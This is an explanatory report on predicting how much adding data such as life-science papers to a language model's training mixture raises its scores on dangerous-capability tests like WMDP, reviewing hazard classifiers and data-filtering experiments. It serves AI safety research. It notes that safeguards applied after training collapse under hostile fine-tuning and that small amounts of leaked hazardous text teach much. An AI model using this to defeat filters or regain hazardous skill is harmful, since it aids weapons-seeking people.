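# Predicting the dangerous-capability uplift of a data mixture before training on it

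## What is being forecast, and why before training?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from very large quantities of existing text, and the choice of that text strongly affects what the model can do. Developers regularly add new material, such as code, mathematics and scientific papers, and some of it may teach a model things that would help a person make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Predicting the dangerous-capability uplift of a data mixture means estimating, before paying for a training run, how much a proposed addition would raise the model's scores on tests of such abilities.

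### Phases, tokens and shares

Training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, as the average over all tokens of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A correct token given probability 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one given probability 0.1 contributes 2.30. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training comes last and uses worked examples and rewards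 for good outputs to turn the model into an assistant or an agent.

Many developers now add a phase called midtraining between pretraining and posttraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as a phase, shorter than pretraining, that mixes specialised data such as code or mathematics with general text. Developers usually also reduce the learning rate quickly during this phase, as *ReMiT* (2026) describes, so that updates to the parameters get smaller, which is why it is also commonly called annealing. Continued pretraining trains a pretrained model further with the same next-token objective, typically after a complete switch to the new domain. Liu and colleagues treat it as the limiting case of midtraining, in which the share of general text falls to zero.

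Pretraining and midtraining datasets differ a good deal in size between developers. The open model family in *Olmo 3* (2025) had 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data and a midtraining mix of 100 billion. Beam appeared in November 2026, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion tokens for its pretraining, followed by midtraining stages of 850 billion and 100 billion.

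A data mixture is a list of sources with each source's share of the training tokens. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a vector of non-negative shares that sum to one, so raising one share means lowering another. Reflection AI, for instance, gave 45% of its midtraining tokens to coding skills, 30% to science and mathematics and 15% to general knowledge.

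This report uses one example for all the methods. A developer has planned a midtraining phase of 50 billion tokens and wants 2 billion of them, or 4%, to be life-science papers. These sizes are ordinary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their models on 500 billion tokens and then annealed them on 50 billion more. The smallest of the three midtraining samples that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists for the OLMo 2 models is also 50 billion tokens. The midtraining mix in *Olmo 3* contains almost 5 billion tokens of science PDFs from 1.2 million documents. At that average length, 2 billion tokens come to about 480,000 papers, too many for anyone to read. Presumably most would cover topics such as crop genetics and heart disease, and some would describe how to modify viruses.

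In a training history like O'Brien's, 2 billion tokens is less than 0.4% of the total. But the model trains on them late and in concentrated form, which matters. Liu and colleagues varied when code data entered training and how large its share was, and found that the two interact strongly. An early start suited high shares, while a late start needed lower ones. A planned addition is therefore defined by when it enters training as well as by its size.

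### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has skills or knowledge that would help cause severe harm. Some evaluations test skills by giving the model tasks to complete. For Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), testers gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model a command line and ten attempts at each of the 40 puzzles in Cybench, a suite drawn from past hacking competitions. The model solved ten of the puzzles in at least one attempt.

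Other evaluations are written exams. Researchers on training data most often use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so random guessing scores 25%. Because a public exam on how to make weapons would itself be hazardous, the academics and technical consultants who wrote the questions tested knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or is a component of the dangerous kind, and they removed sensitive and export-controlled material. One biology question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The paper describes 4,157 questions, but the current set has 3,668, according to a later revision of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023). Meta counts 1,273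 of them in biology and 408 in chemistry, which leaves 1,987 for cybersecurity.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working sequence of steps. WMDP has other flaws, such as that models can guess some answers from the options alone, but anyone can run it, including on models that have had no post-training.

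### The uplift of a mixture

For an evaluation *k*, the uplift of the mixture is

$$U_k = \mathbb{E}[S_k(\text{with the addition})] - \mathbb{E}[S_k(\text{without it})]$$

where $S_k$ is the score on that evaluation. Both models have the same number of parameters, start from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model), train on the same number of tokens and go through the same post-training. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over chance. Two runs on an identical mixture end in slightly different models if the documents come in a different order, and one model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. A single pair of trained models therefore gives one noisy reading of the uplift.

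The word "uplift" has another use in AI safety. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model, beyond what conventional tools already provide, and measures it as the ratio of the person's performance with the model to their performance without it. This human uplift differs from the uplift of a mixture, which compares two models and involves no person. A mixture can have positive uplift even when there is no human uplift, for instance because any search engine returns the same facts.

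With a fixed budget, the 2 billion tokens of papers push out 2 billion tokens of something else. The neutral choice is to shrink every existing source in proportion. If $m_i$ is the old share of source *i* and *w* the share of the addition, the new share is $(1-w)\,m_i$. With *w* at 0.04, a source that had 5 billion tokens keeps 4.8 billion. The developer may prefer to cut one particular source, and then the uplift changes, because it is always a comparison with the text that made way. In *Olmo 3*, the test of a new dataset compares it with an equal amount of general web text. O'Brien and colleagues did something different in one of their models: where they removed hazardous documents from the annealing data, they put in documents that a keyword list had flagged and a classifier had then cleared, so that the amount of scientific text stayed about the same. Life-science papers would probably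 show a larger uplift on WMDP's biology questions against web pages than against other biology. (A developer could also lengthen the phase to 52 billion tokens and displace nothing. The comparison then mixes the effect of the papers with the effect of more training.)

### Four forecasts

A developer can ask for more or less from a forecast, and the difficulty climbs steeply.

The least demanding forecast is a list of the evaluations whose scores will change. The subject matter of the data is a fair guide to which ones. Liu and colleagues midtrained a one-billion-parameter model on a mix with 20% code. After fine-tuning, its loss on Python code was 1.888, compared with 2.174 for the same model given only general web text. A mix with 12% mathematics did not change the Python loss but cut the loss on school mathematics problems from 0.942 to 0.851. WMDP's biology questions cover virology, viral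 vectors and the reconstruction of viruses from genetic sequences, which all appear in life-science papers. In the running example, the WMDP biology score is therefore the obvious candidate to change, while the Cybench score is unlikely to.

The direction of the change is harder to forecast because it depends on the text removed as well as the text added. The code mix that helped so much with Python slightly worsened the model's loss on science questions, from 1.858 to 1.873. In the running example, the biology score should rise if it changes at all, but the cybersecurity score could fall slightly because the papers replace some code.

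A forecast can also give the size of the change, but the evaluation limits how small a change it can detect. On 1,273 questions, a model that gets about half right has a 95% margin of error of roughly 2.7 percentage points. For the difference between two such models, the margin is about 3.9 points, though comparing them question by question reduces it somewhat. One pair of full training runs therefore could not confirm a forecast of a one-point uplift, even if it is correct.

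The hardest thing to forecast is whether the model will cross a danger threshold. This requires the model's score without the added data, the uplift, the error on both, and a threshold expressed as a score. A small uplift can matter much more to a model just below the threshold than to one far below it. Developers mostly have not expressed their thresholds as scores. Meta describes one of its cyber thresholds as the automated, end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network, which does not correspond to any number of correct WMDP answers. Reflection AI rates Beam's risk as "Limited" relative to comparable open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), so its threshold shifts whenever another company releases a stronger one.

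### Why not train first and measure afterwards?

For a small model, this is a reasonable plan. *Olmo 3* reports a training speed of 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU for its 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 50-billion-token phase takes about 1,800 GPU-hours, or one day on 75 GPUs. A developer at that scale could, and probably should, train the model both ways and compare the results.

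Training models with and without each addition becomes impractical as models grow. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of parameters used for each token. By that rule, Beam's midtraining, with 950 billion tokens and 23.4 billion active parameters, needed about sixty times as much compute as the small example. The comparison must also include post-training, because the scores that matter for release come from the finished model. Reflection AI ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 GPUs, and a with-and-without comparison would double that for every addition under consideration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

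Cost would matter less if developers could remove an unwelcome capability after finding it. Methods for this exist, but they mostly suppress knowledge without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safety techniques applied after pretraining have generally not held up beyond a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. They tested one of the better techniques, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. It quickly lost its effect, even when they fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles. The problem is worse for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies after release.

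Another reason to forecast before training is that new data can cast doubt on a developer's argument that its model is safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) observes that developers of current systems rely largely on inability claims, whether or not they state them explicitly. An inability claim holds that a model is safe because it lacks a given dangerous capability, even with every safeguard switched off. Developers support the claim with evaluations in which the model fails at tasks that experts chose to stand in for the real harm. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), the standard argument also assumes that the model will stay incapable as it learns or as developers modify it during deployment. New training data puts the same kind of assumption in doubt at an earlier stage. The evaluations describe the model before the new data was added, and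 until someone tests the new model, developers can only forecast whether the results still hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that several developers have already released models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

Current practice would allow a forecast but does not yet include one. Reflection AI fixes the exact order of its pretraining data in advance, and a separate job checks the data's sources and their shares of the mixture before training starts. The company can also add new data to a run already under way. Its pretraining filters dealt with duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and it lists detection tailored to individual harms as future work. The report's evaluations of biological, chemical and cyber risk were of the finished model, Beam.

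### Four families of method

Four kinds of technique could supply the missing estimate.

- A hazard classifier reads the proposed text and scores each document for hazardous content, so it needs the text and some labelled examples but no training run of the language model. It is cheap: O'Brien and colleagues put their classifier stage at 0.83% of the computation for training, and their whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.
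- In a proxy run, the developer trains a smaller model, or the same model for a shorter time, with and without the addition, which takes a starting checkpoint, a sample of the new text and a test on which so small a run registers anything. The design in *Olmo 3* sets 5 billion new tokens plus 5 billion web tokens against 10 billion web tokens, about 720 GPU-hours for the pair at the 7-billion-parameter speed, and *KletterMix* (2026) describes similar runs of 12 billion tokens on a single machine with eight GPUs.
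- A mixture scaling law is a formula for the loss as a function of the shares, and often of model size and token count, which researchers fit to the results of many small runs on different mixtures. It needs a held-out text whose loss can stand in for the dangerous skill, and nearly all of the cost lies in the fitting runs, after which each new mixture costs almost nothing to assess.
- Training-data attribution estimates how much particular documents change a model's outputs or loss, commonly from gradients, the quantities that determine how training adjusts each parameter. It needs the parameters of an existing model, the candidate documents and the evaluation questions, and its cost grows with the size of the model and the number of documents.

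## Does a hazard classifier's score predict what a model will learn?

Developers use hazard classifiers mainly to decide which documents to leave out of training, which only requires scores that rank more hazardous documents above less hazardous ones. Forecasting requires a stable relation between the amount of high-scoring text in a planned addition to the training data and how much that addition would raise the model's score on an evaluation. Classifiers find hazardous text, often very well, but experiments have not yet established such a relation.

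### Five kinds of classifier

The crudest hazard classifier is a keyword list. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, pruned the result to 6,178 terms, and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The list includes "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, but also "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", so it also flags many harmless papers. Its advantage is speed, since looking up strings needs no GPU.

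A bag-of-words model learns from labelled examples how strongly each word indicates one class or the other, and largely ignores word order. The usual program for this is fastText. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on selecting web text for training, used fastText to pick out high-quality pages and got better datasets when the program also counted pairs of neighbouring words. Such a model may learn a text's form instead of its subject. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a fastText quality filter whose examples of good text were mostly questions and answers. Many pages that scored zero were well written and informative, and they probably scored zero because they read like news articles. A hazard classifier could fail in the same way if all its hazardous examples are scientific papers.

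A fine-tuned small language model uses context, so it can distinguish a computer virus from a biological one. The developer takes a pretrained model, often with a few hundred million parameters or fewer, and trains it on labelled documents to output a single number, the score. O'Brien's group used about 198,000 documents. They had another model rewrite the hazardous papers as lectures, exams and articles so that the classifier would train on the same knowledge in several forms. Style remains a problem for classifiers in general. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted web pages to look like Wikipedia, which reversed a widely used educational-quality classifier's decision on about 7% of them.

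A large language model can classify documents as hazardous without special training. The developer gives it a document and a written description of what counts as hazardous, and asks whether the document fits. This costs far more per document than any other option.

The fifth method compares the losses of two language models, a general one and one with extra exposure to hazardous text. If the specialised model finds a document *x* much easier to predict, the document probably resembles the hazardous text:

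$$h(x) = L_{\text{general}}(x) - L_{\text{specialised}}(x)$$

A paper with a loss of 2.9 under the general model and 2.3 under the specialised one scores 0.6, the difference between the two, while a cookery page scores about zero or less. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) introduced the idea, using a similar difference to choose which examples a model should train on next. In that paper, the first term was the loss under the model being trained, so examples it had already learnt scored low. The hazard score uses the loss under a fixed model instead, so it measures only how closely a text resembles the specialised model's training data.

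### Precision, recall and F1

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall and terrible precision, so researchers often report F1, a kind of average that is high only when both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

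O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list had 98% recall and 44% precision, giving an F1 of 0.61, on a test set in which about a third of the documents were hazardous.

These figures depend heavily on the test set. The published numbers imply that the keyword list wrongly flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in the test set (its false-positive rate), but the same list flagged only 8.4% of the web pages in the pretraining corpus. The harmless test documents were much harder to classify because they were largely biology papers and web pages that the list had already flagged. Readers can infer little about how a classifier will do on new data from a precision or F1 score quoted without its test set.

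### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tested directly whether a classifier's accuracy carries over to what a model learns in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They tried all five kinds of classifier, including two versions each of the prompted model and the loss comparison.

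They had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. For harmless documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. For harmful ones, a version of the same model without training to refuse requests answered questions from WMDP. On this test set, the best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, prompted with a description of harmful content, with an F1 of 0.96. A fine-tuned model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku came second with 0.94. (The researchers left the keyword list out of this comparison because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.)

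Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the entire corpus would have cost too much, so the small fine-tuned classifier scanned everything. The researchers compared three filters: the classifier alone, the classifier followed by the prompted model, and the classifier with a list of hazardous names used in parallel to flag documents.

They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data with the same number of examples. The fine-tuned classifier alone made the best filter. At the chosen threshold, a score of 0.939, it lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an error of 0.4 points. Because guessing alone scores 25%, the researchers measured the change in the part of the score above chance:

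$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

The study reports this drop of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy as a 33% relative reduction. If the two errors are independent, the relative reduction could easily be 28% or 39%. The result is still evidence that the score is related to what a model learns. The filtered model trained on just as many documents and did no worse on general knowledge, prose or code, so the text above the threshold contributed more to WMDP accuracy than the text that replaced it.

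Despite the prompted model's high F1, the filter that used it as a second step did not lower the WMDP score and slightly raised it. The small rise could be chance, but the lack of a reduction is harder to explain that way. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test, and that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from labelled examples. The test may also have favoured the prompted model because the same model wrote the documents. In addition, every harmful test document was an answer to an exam question, which few hazardous passages in a web corpus are. O'Brien and colleagues also got no further reduction in average WMDP scores when they added a classifier after their keyword list, but that classifier was meant to let harmless documents back in.

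A developer who had picked the filter by F1 would have picked the wrong one. This matters more for forecasting than for filtering, because a forecast has to get the size of the effect right.

### Rare hazards and false alarms

A hazard classifier's test score can be misleading partly because test sets typically contain similar numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, whereas hazardous documents are rare in a real corpus. In a corpus of 10 million documents of which 0.1% are hazardous, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 9,500 hazardous documents and 99,900 harmless ones.

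| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 99,900 | 109,400 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 9,890,100 | 9,890,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 109,000 documents, of which only about 9% are hazardous. Its F1 on the corpus is 0.16, although it would be 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of hazardous and non-hazardous documents.

The count of flags is consequently a poor guide to the amount of hazardous text. In principle one can correct it. If *q* is the share of documents flagged, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the hazardous share is

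$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

With *q* at 1.094%, the formula gives the true 0.1%. But if the developer's estimate of the false-positive rate *f* is off by 0.05 percentage points, the formula gives 0.05% when *f* is 1.05% and 0.15% when *f* is 0.95%.

Reading a sample works better. If experts read 1,000 of the flagged documents and find 87 hazardous ones, the estimated precision is 8.7%, give or take 1.7 points, so about 7,600 to 11,400 of all the flagged documents are hazardous. The hazardous documents that the classifier missed are much harder to count because they make up only one in 20,000 of the unflagged documents. A reader who checked 1,000 unflagged documents would almost certainly find none.

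A model can learn a good deal from the hazardous documents a filter misses, even if it misses only 500 out of 10,000. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to keep it from learning Spanish by filtering out the Spanish stories. The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly once even a small share of those stories escaped the filter. Larger models generally learn more from each example, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), it is unclear whether they therefore need filters with higher recall.

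### Text about a hazard and text that teaches it

Even a classifier that labeled every document correctly would not fully predict what a model will learn, because its score reflects what a document is about, not how much training on it changes the model. A news report on a nerve-agent attack is about a hazard but teaches almost no chemistry. A manual on keeping cell cultures alive mentions no weapon, but a model may need that information to answer questions about growing viruses.

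In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) train classifiers to find text relevant to a field of knowledge and use relevance as a proxy for influence on capability. They expect errors in both directions, since some relevant text has no influence and some influential text contains none of the target knowledge. They argue that the proxy still works well on the whole, because their filters did weaken the models in the target field. That is a fair defence of filtering, since a filter can remove a lot of text that has no influence and still succeed. But in a forecast based on the number of flagged documents, each such document makes the estimate too high.

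Research on tracing individual facts has found the same gap. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) tried to trace an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to passages in its training data. Keyword search was better than the best influence method at finding passages that state a fact, but passages that don't state the fact could still influence the model's prediction. The two kinds overlapped more as models improved, so classifier scores may better predict what the latest models learn.

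Training on text can even raise a model's WMDP score when the text contains no correct hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite papers on hazardous biology so that the content was false, hoping that training on the result would make their filtered models more ignorant, but it often raised the models' scores. They suspect that biological-sounding text was enough to help the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. A good classifier might well label such text harmless. A forecast based on that label would underestimate the WMDP score, though it might be about right as a forecast of actual danger.

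A large change in the amount of relevant text can also have little effect. OpenAI gave its open-weight model gpt-oss about half as much biology-related pretraining data as its earlier model o4-mini, and expected weaker results in biology. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the two after similar training to stop them refusing, and found no substantial difference. They are different models, so this is much weaker evidence than a comparison of two models that differ only in their data. One plausible explanation is that the data repeats the same facts, so if a fact appears in forty documents, removing twenty of them may not matter much.

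Equal amounts of relevant data can also have very unequal effects. The clearest case comes from protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed all viral proteins from the training data of a 3-billion-parameter model. Among the viral families with enough test sequences to measure, the retroviruses alone accounted for about 77.5% of the resulting damage to the model's predictions of viral sequences. When the model ranked the effects of mutations, its correlation with laboratory results fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Counting viral sequences would not have predicted these differences. Removing the same data also did more damage to a larger model, lowering the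 average correlation on viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion.

Quality classifiers, which developers use far more widely, have a similar history. Filtering with them reliably improves benchmark results, but *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that the gains do not come from the surviving text resembling the high-quality examples, which had been the natural explanation. In some experiments, training on the filtered text even beat training on the high-quality examples themselves. So a classifier can be useful for years while its users misunderstand why it works, which makes it risky to extrapolate from its scores.

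### Labels for single tokens

Some of the mismatch comes from scoring whole documents. Shilov and colleagues point out that hazardous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and a document-level classifier can only flag the whole text or none of it. A 4,000-token vaccine paper with 200 tokens on making a virus more transmissible therefore counts as either 4,000 hazardous tokens or zero.

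Rathi and Radford instead label each token, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. The classifier has to use the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can be a medical or a computer-security term, and it should mark whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter". For the same loss of medical ability, a filter built on these labels did less damage to neighbouring knowledge than one that removed whole documents, although the document classifier had the higher F1 (0.941 against 0.894). These scores come from different labelling tasks, so they do not show which classifier is better, and this is another reason not to choose one by F1.

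For a forecast, token labels give a better measure of the volume of hazardous text. But a label still shows what a token is about, not how much it influences what the model learns. Rathi and Radford suggest choosing text by its estimated influence, which training-data attribution methods estimate.

### From a flag count to a forecast

In the running example, the developer has about 480,000 life-science papers. Suppose 1% of them, or 4,800, are hazardous. A classifier with 95% recall finds 4,560 of these. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 4,750 harmless papers, for a total of about 9,300. But a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate on web pages will probably have a higher rate on these papers, because a paper on influenza vaccines resembles hazardous virology far more than a typical web page does. At a 10% false-positive rate, it would flag about 52,000 of the same papers.

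The choice of unit adds to the confusion. The average paper has about 4,200 tokens, so the 52,000 flagged papers contain 217 million tokens and the 4,800 hazardous ones contain 20 million. If only a twentieth of the text in each hazardous paper is hazardous, the figure is 1 million. A report could give any of these counts as the amount of hazardous text in the planned addition, and none of them is in units of WMDP accuracy.

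To convert one into the other, the developer has to calibrate the classifier, starting with a fixed score threshold. *DataComp-LM* set its threshold at a percentile, and O'Brien and colleagues used a score of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of their annealing data. A percentile threshold makes sense for a filter, but it flags the same share of any collection, whether it consists of virology or poetry. The developer also can't reuse a threshold from another classifier. O'Brien's 0.0105 and Anthropic's 0.939 come from different classifiers with different scales, and neither is the probability that a document is hazardous. Once the threshold is fixed, experts should read a sample of the flagged papers to estimate the classifier's precision on this collection.

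The harder part is to measure how the score responds. The developer would train the same model with several amounts of flagged text, keep the total number of tokens constant, and fit a curve

$$\hat{U}_k = g_k(H)$$

where *H* is the corrected amount of hazardous text and $\hat{U}_k$ is the predicted uplift on evaluation *k*. The pair of models from Chen and colleagues supplies a single point on such a curve, a difference of 2.9 points, and their write-up does not state how much text the filter removed. A straight line through one point would be a guess anyway. If the first few million tokens teach most of what there is to learn, as the Spanish stories suggest, a line drawn through a large amount will underestimate the effect of a small one.

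Some of the runs should add only papers that the classifier did not flag. If these raise the biology score about as much as the flagged papers do, then the gain comes from general biology, and the flag count is the wrong thing to measure. The curve would also hold only for the model size and training phase of the runs used to fit it, given how much the effect of viral proteins grew with scale.

Small uplifts are hard to detect on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, so the calibration runs would need far more hazardous text than the 20 million tokens in the planned addition. The forecast would then depend on the shape of the curve at its low end, where the developer has the least evidence.

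## How much has removing or adding hazardous data changed capability in experiments?

Estimating how much a capability score changes with the amount of hazardous text requires models that differ only in their training data. Pretraining such models is expensive, and few groups have published results. Nearly all of them removed hazardous material and compared the resulting model with one trained on everything. A developer who plans to add hazardous material needs experiments that measure the effect of adding it, and there is much less evidence from those.

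### Filtering a 7-billion-parameter language model

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered text and several on text filtered to remove hazardous biology. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered runs repeated a little of the remaining text. One full run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs. The group stopped training once the unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and used the rest of its budget for filtering experiments.

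The strong filter discarded every document that the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 35 million web pages) and 9.36% of the documents in the annealing phase. In a weaker version, a classifier fine-tuned from ModernBERT, a small language model, re-examined the flagged annealing documents, and the filter discarded only 4.96% of all annealing documents.

The researchers tested the models on two versions of the WMDP biology questions. The multiple-choice version has 868 questions and leaves out those that three other models all answered correctly from the answer options alone. The completion version doesn't show the options, and the model's answer is whichever of the four it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Random guessing scores 25% on both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column gives the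 average over four tests of general knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Completion | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keyword list | Keyword list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keyword list | List and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
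| List and classifier | Keyword list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

On the multiple-choice version, the strong filter lowered the score by 7.6 points, or 42% of the part above chance. The comparable figure for Anthropic's filter was 33%. On the completion version, the strong filter removed everything above chance. The measured effect of removing the same data therefore depends on the test format, so a forecast has to specify the format as well as the subject.

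The drop is too large to be sampling error, because the 95% margin on a difference between two models is about 4.6 points on 868 questions. The differences among the four filters on this version of the test fall within that margin. O'Brien's group also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had less training on exam-style questions. They trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed just under ten points.

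The filters did little harm to general capability. The clearest drop was on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, where the strong filter lowered the score from 44.9% to 43.2%.

### Larger models get more out of the same data

O'Brien and colleagues trained only one size of model, so their results don't show how the effect changes with scale. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. They could not train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities, so they instead removed medical text and tried to preserve neighbouring knowledge of biology. One of their filters removed whole documents. Another, called token removal, replaced each medical token with a placeholder that the model was never trained to predict.

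They express the effect as a compute slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on the filtered model, $L$ is that model's loss on medical text, and $C_0(L)$ is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. The model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Both filters had smaller effects on smaller models.

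A 7,000-fold slowdown can correspond to a moderate change in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. For example, if ten times the compute lowered loss by 10%, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 17% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown a loss about 50% higher. The 7,000 figure also seems to be an extrapolation. When tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so the 61-million-parameter model used only about 900 times less compute than the largest one. An unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute than the largest would be smaller than any in the stated range.

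Maiwald and colleagues found the same growth with model size in protein language models. They trained ESM-2-style models at five sizes, each on about 315 billion tokens, with and without viral proteins, which made up 0.88% of the sequences. The table shows how removing these proteins changed the loss on viral sequences and the models' ability to rank the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Ranking ability is measured by correlation with laboratory results, averaged over 31 datasets. The p-value is the probability of a change in the correlation at least that large if filtering had no effect.

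| Parameters | Rise in loss | Change in correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | 0.84 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0.82 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 0.26 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 0.003 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 0.0003 |

The loss responded at every size, but the mutation test showed nothing reliable below 650 million parameters. Someone who had trained only the three smaller sizes could easily have concluded that viral data doesn't help a model predict mutations. (Maiwald's group trained one model for each combination of size and data, so the p-values cover variation between laboratory datasets but not between training runs.)

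The gap grows with model size because the unfiltered models improve faster. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the viral data and by 0.071 without it. On other proteins, both sets of models gained about 0.23. Longer training also widened the gap. At 650 million parameters, removing viral proteins and their close relatives raised the loss on viral sequences by 0.058 after 25,000 training steps and by 0.147 after 150,000.

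Rathi and Radford also found that their smaller models, even without filtering, were too weak on medical benchmarks to show the filter's effect. Only the 1.8-billion-parameter models did well enough, after training on educational web text and about 122,000 practice questions. At that size, models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. When answering patients' questions in free text, the models trained with token filtering were correct less than about a tenth as often as unfiltered models, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

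Maiwald and colleagues add that Roland and colleagues (2026) reported the same trend in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, for language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The agreement across text and proteins makes the trend fairly credible within this range, but it could reverse in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might pick up a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through a filter. Filtered and unfiltered models would then become more alike again, because either could learn the skill from a handful of documents. The largest model in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

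### Small amounts can do much of the work

In the running example, perhaps 20 million of the 2 billion new tokens come from hazardous papers, so the effect of small amounts of hazardous data matters most. Several results suggest that capability rises steeply with the first hazardous data added and then levels off.

Rathi and Radford tested this indirectly by making their own filter less accurate. They randomly flipped some labels from their best token classifier, which already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping one label in ten raises the disagreement to about 19%. In models of up to 521 million parameters, the first small increases in error weakened the filter considerably, and further increases had less and less effect. A flipped label can also remove a harmless token, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the medical text that got through, but that text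 is the more likely reason the models' medical loss improved.

The difference between the two kinds of filter supports the same conclusion. A document filter leaves medical passages in pages that are mostly about something else, and with those passages in the data, the slowdown was about 30-fold instead of 7,000-fold. Part of the difference may come from the placeholders, which also kept medical words out of the context the model read. Rathi and Radford also cite the older case of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, which learned some basic French from short quotations in them.

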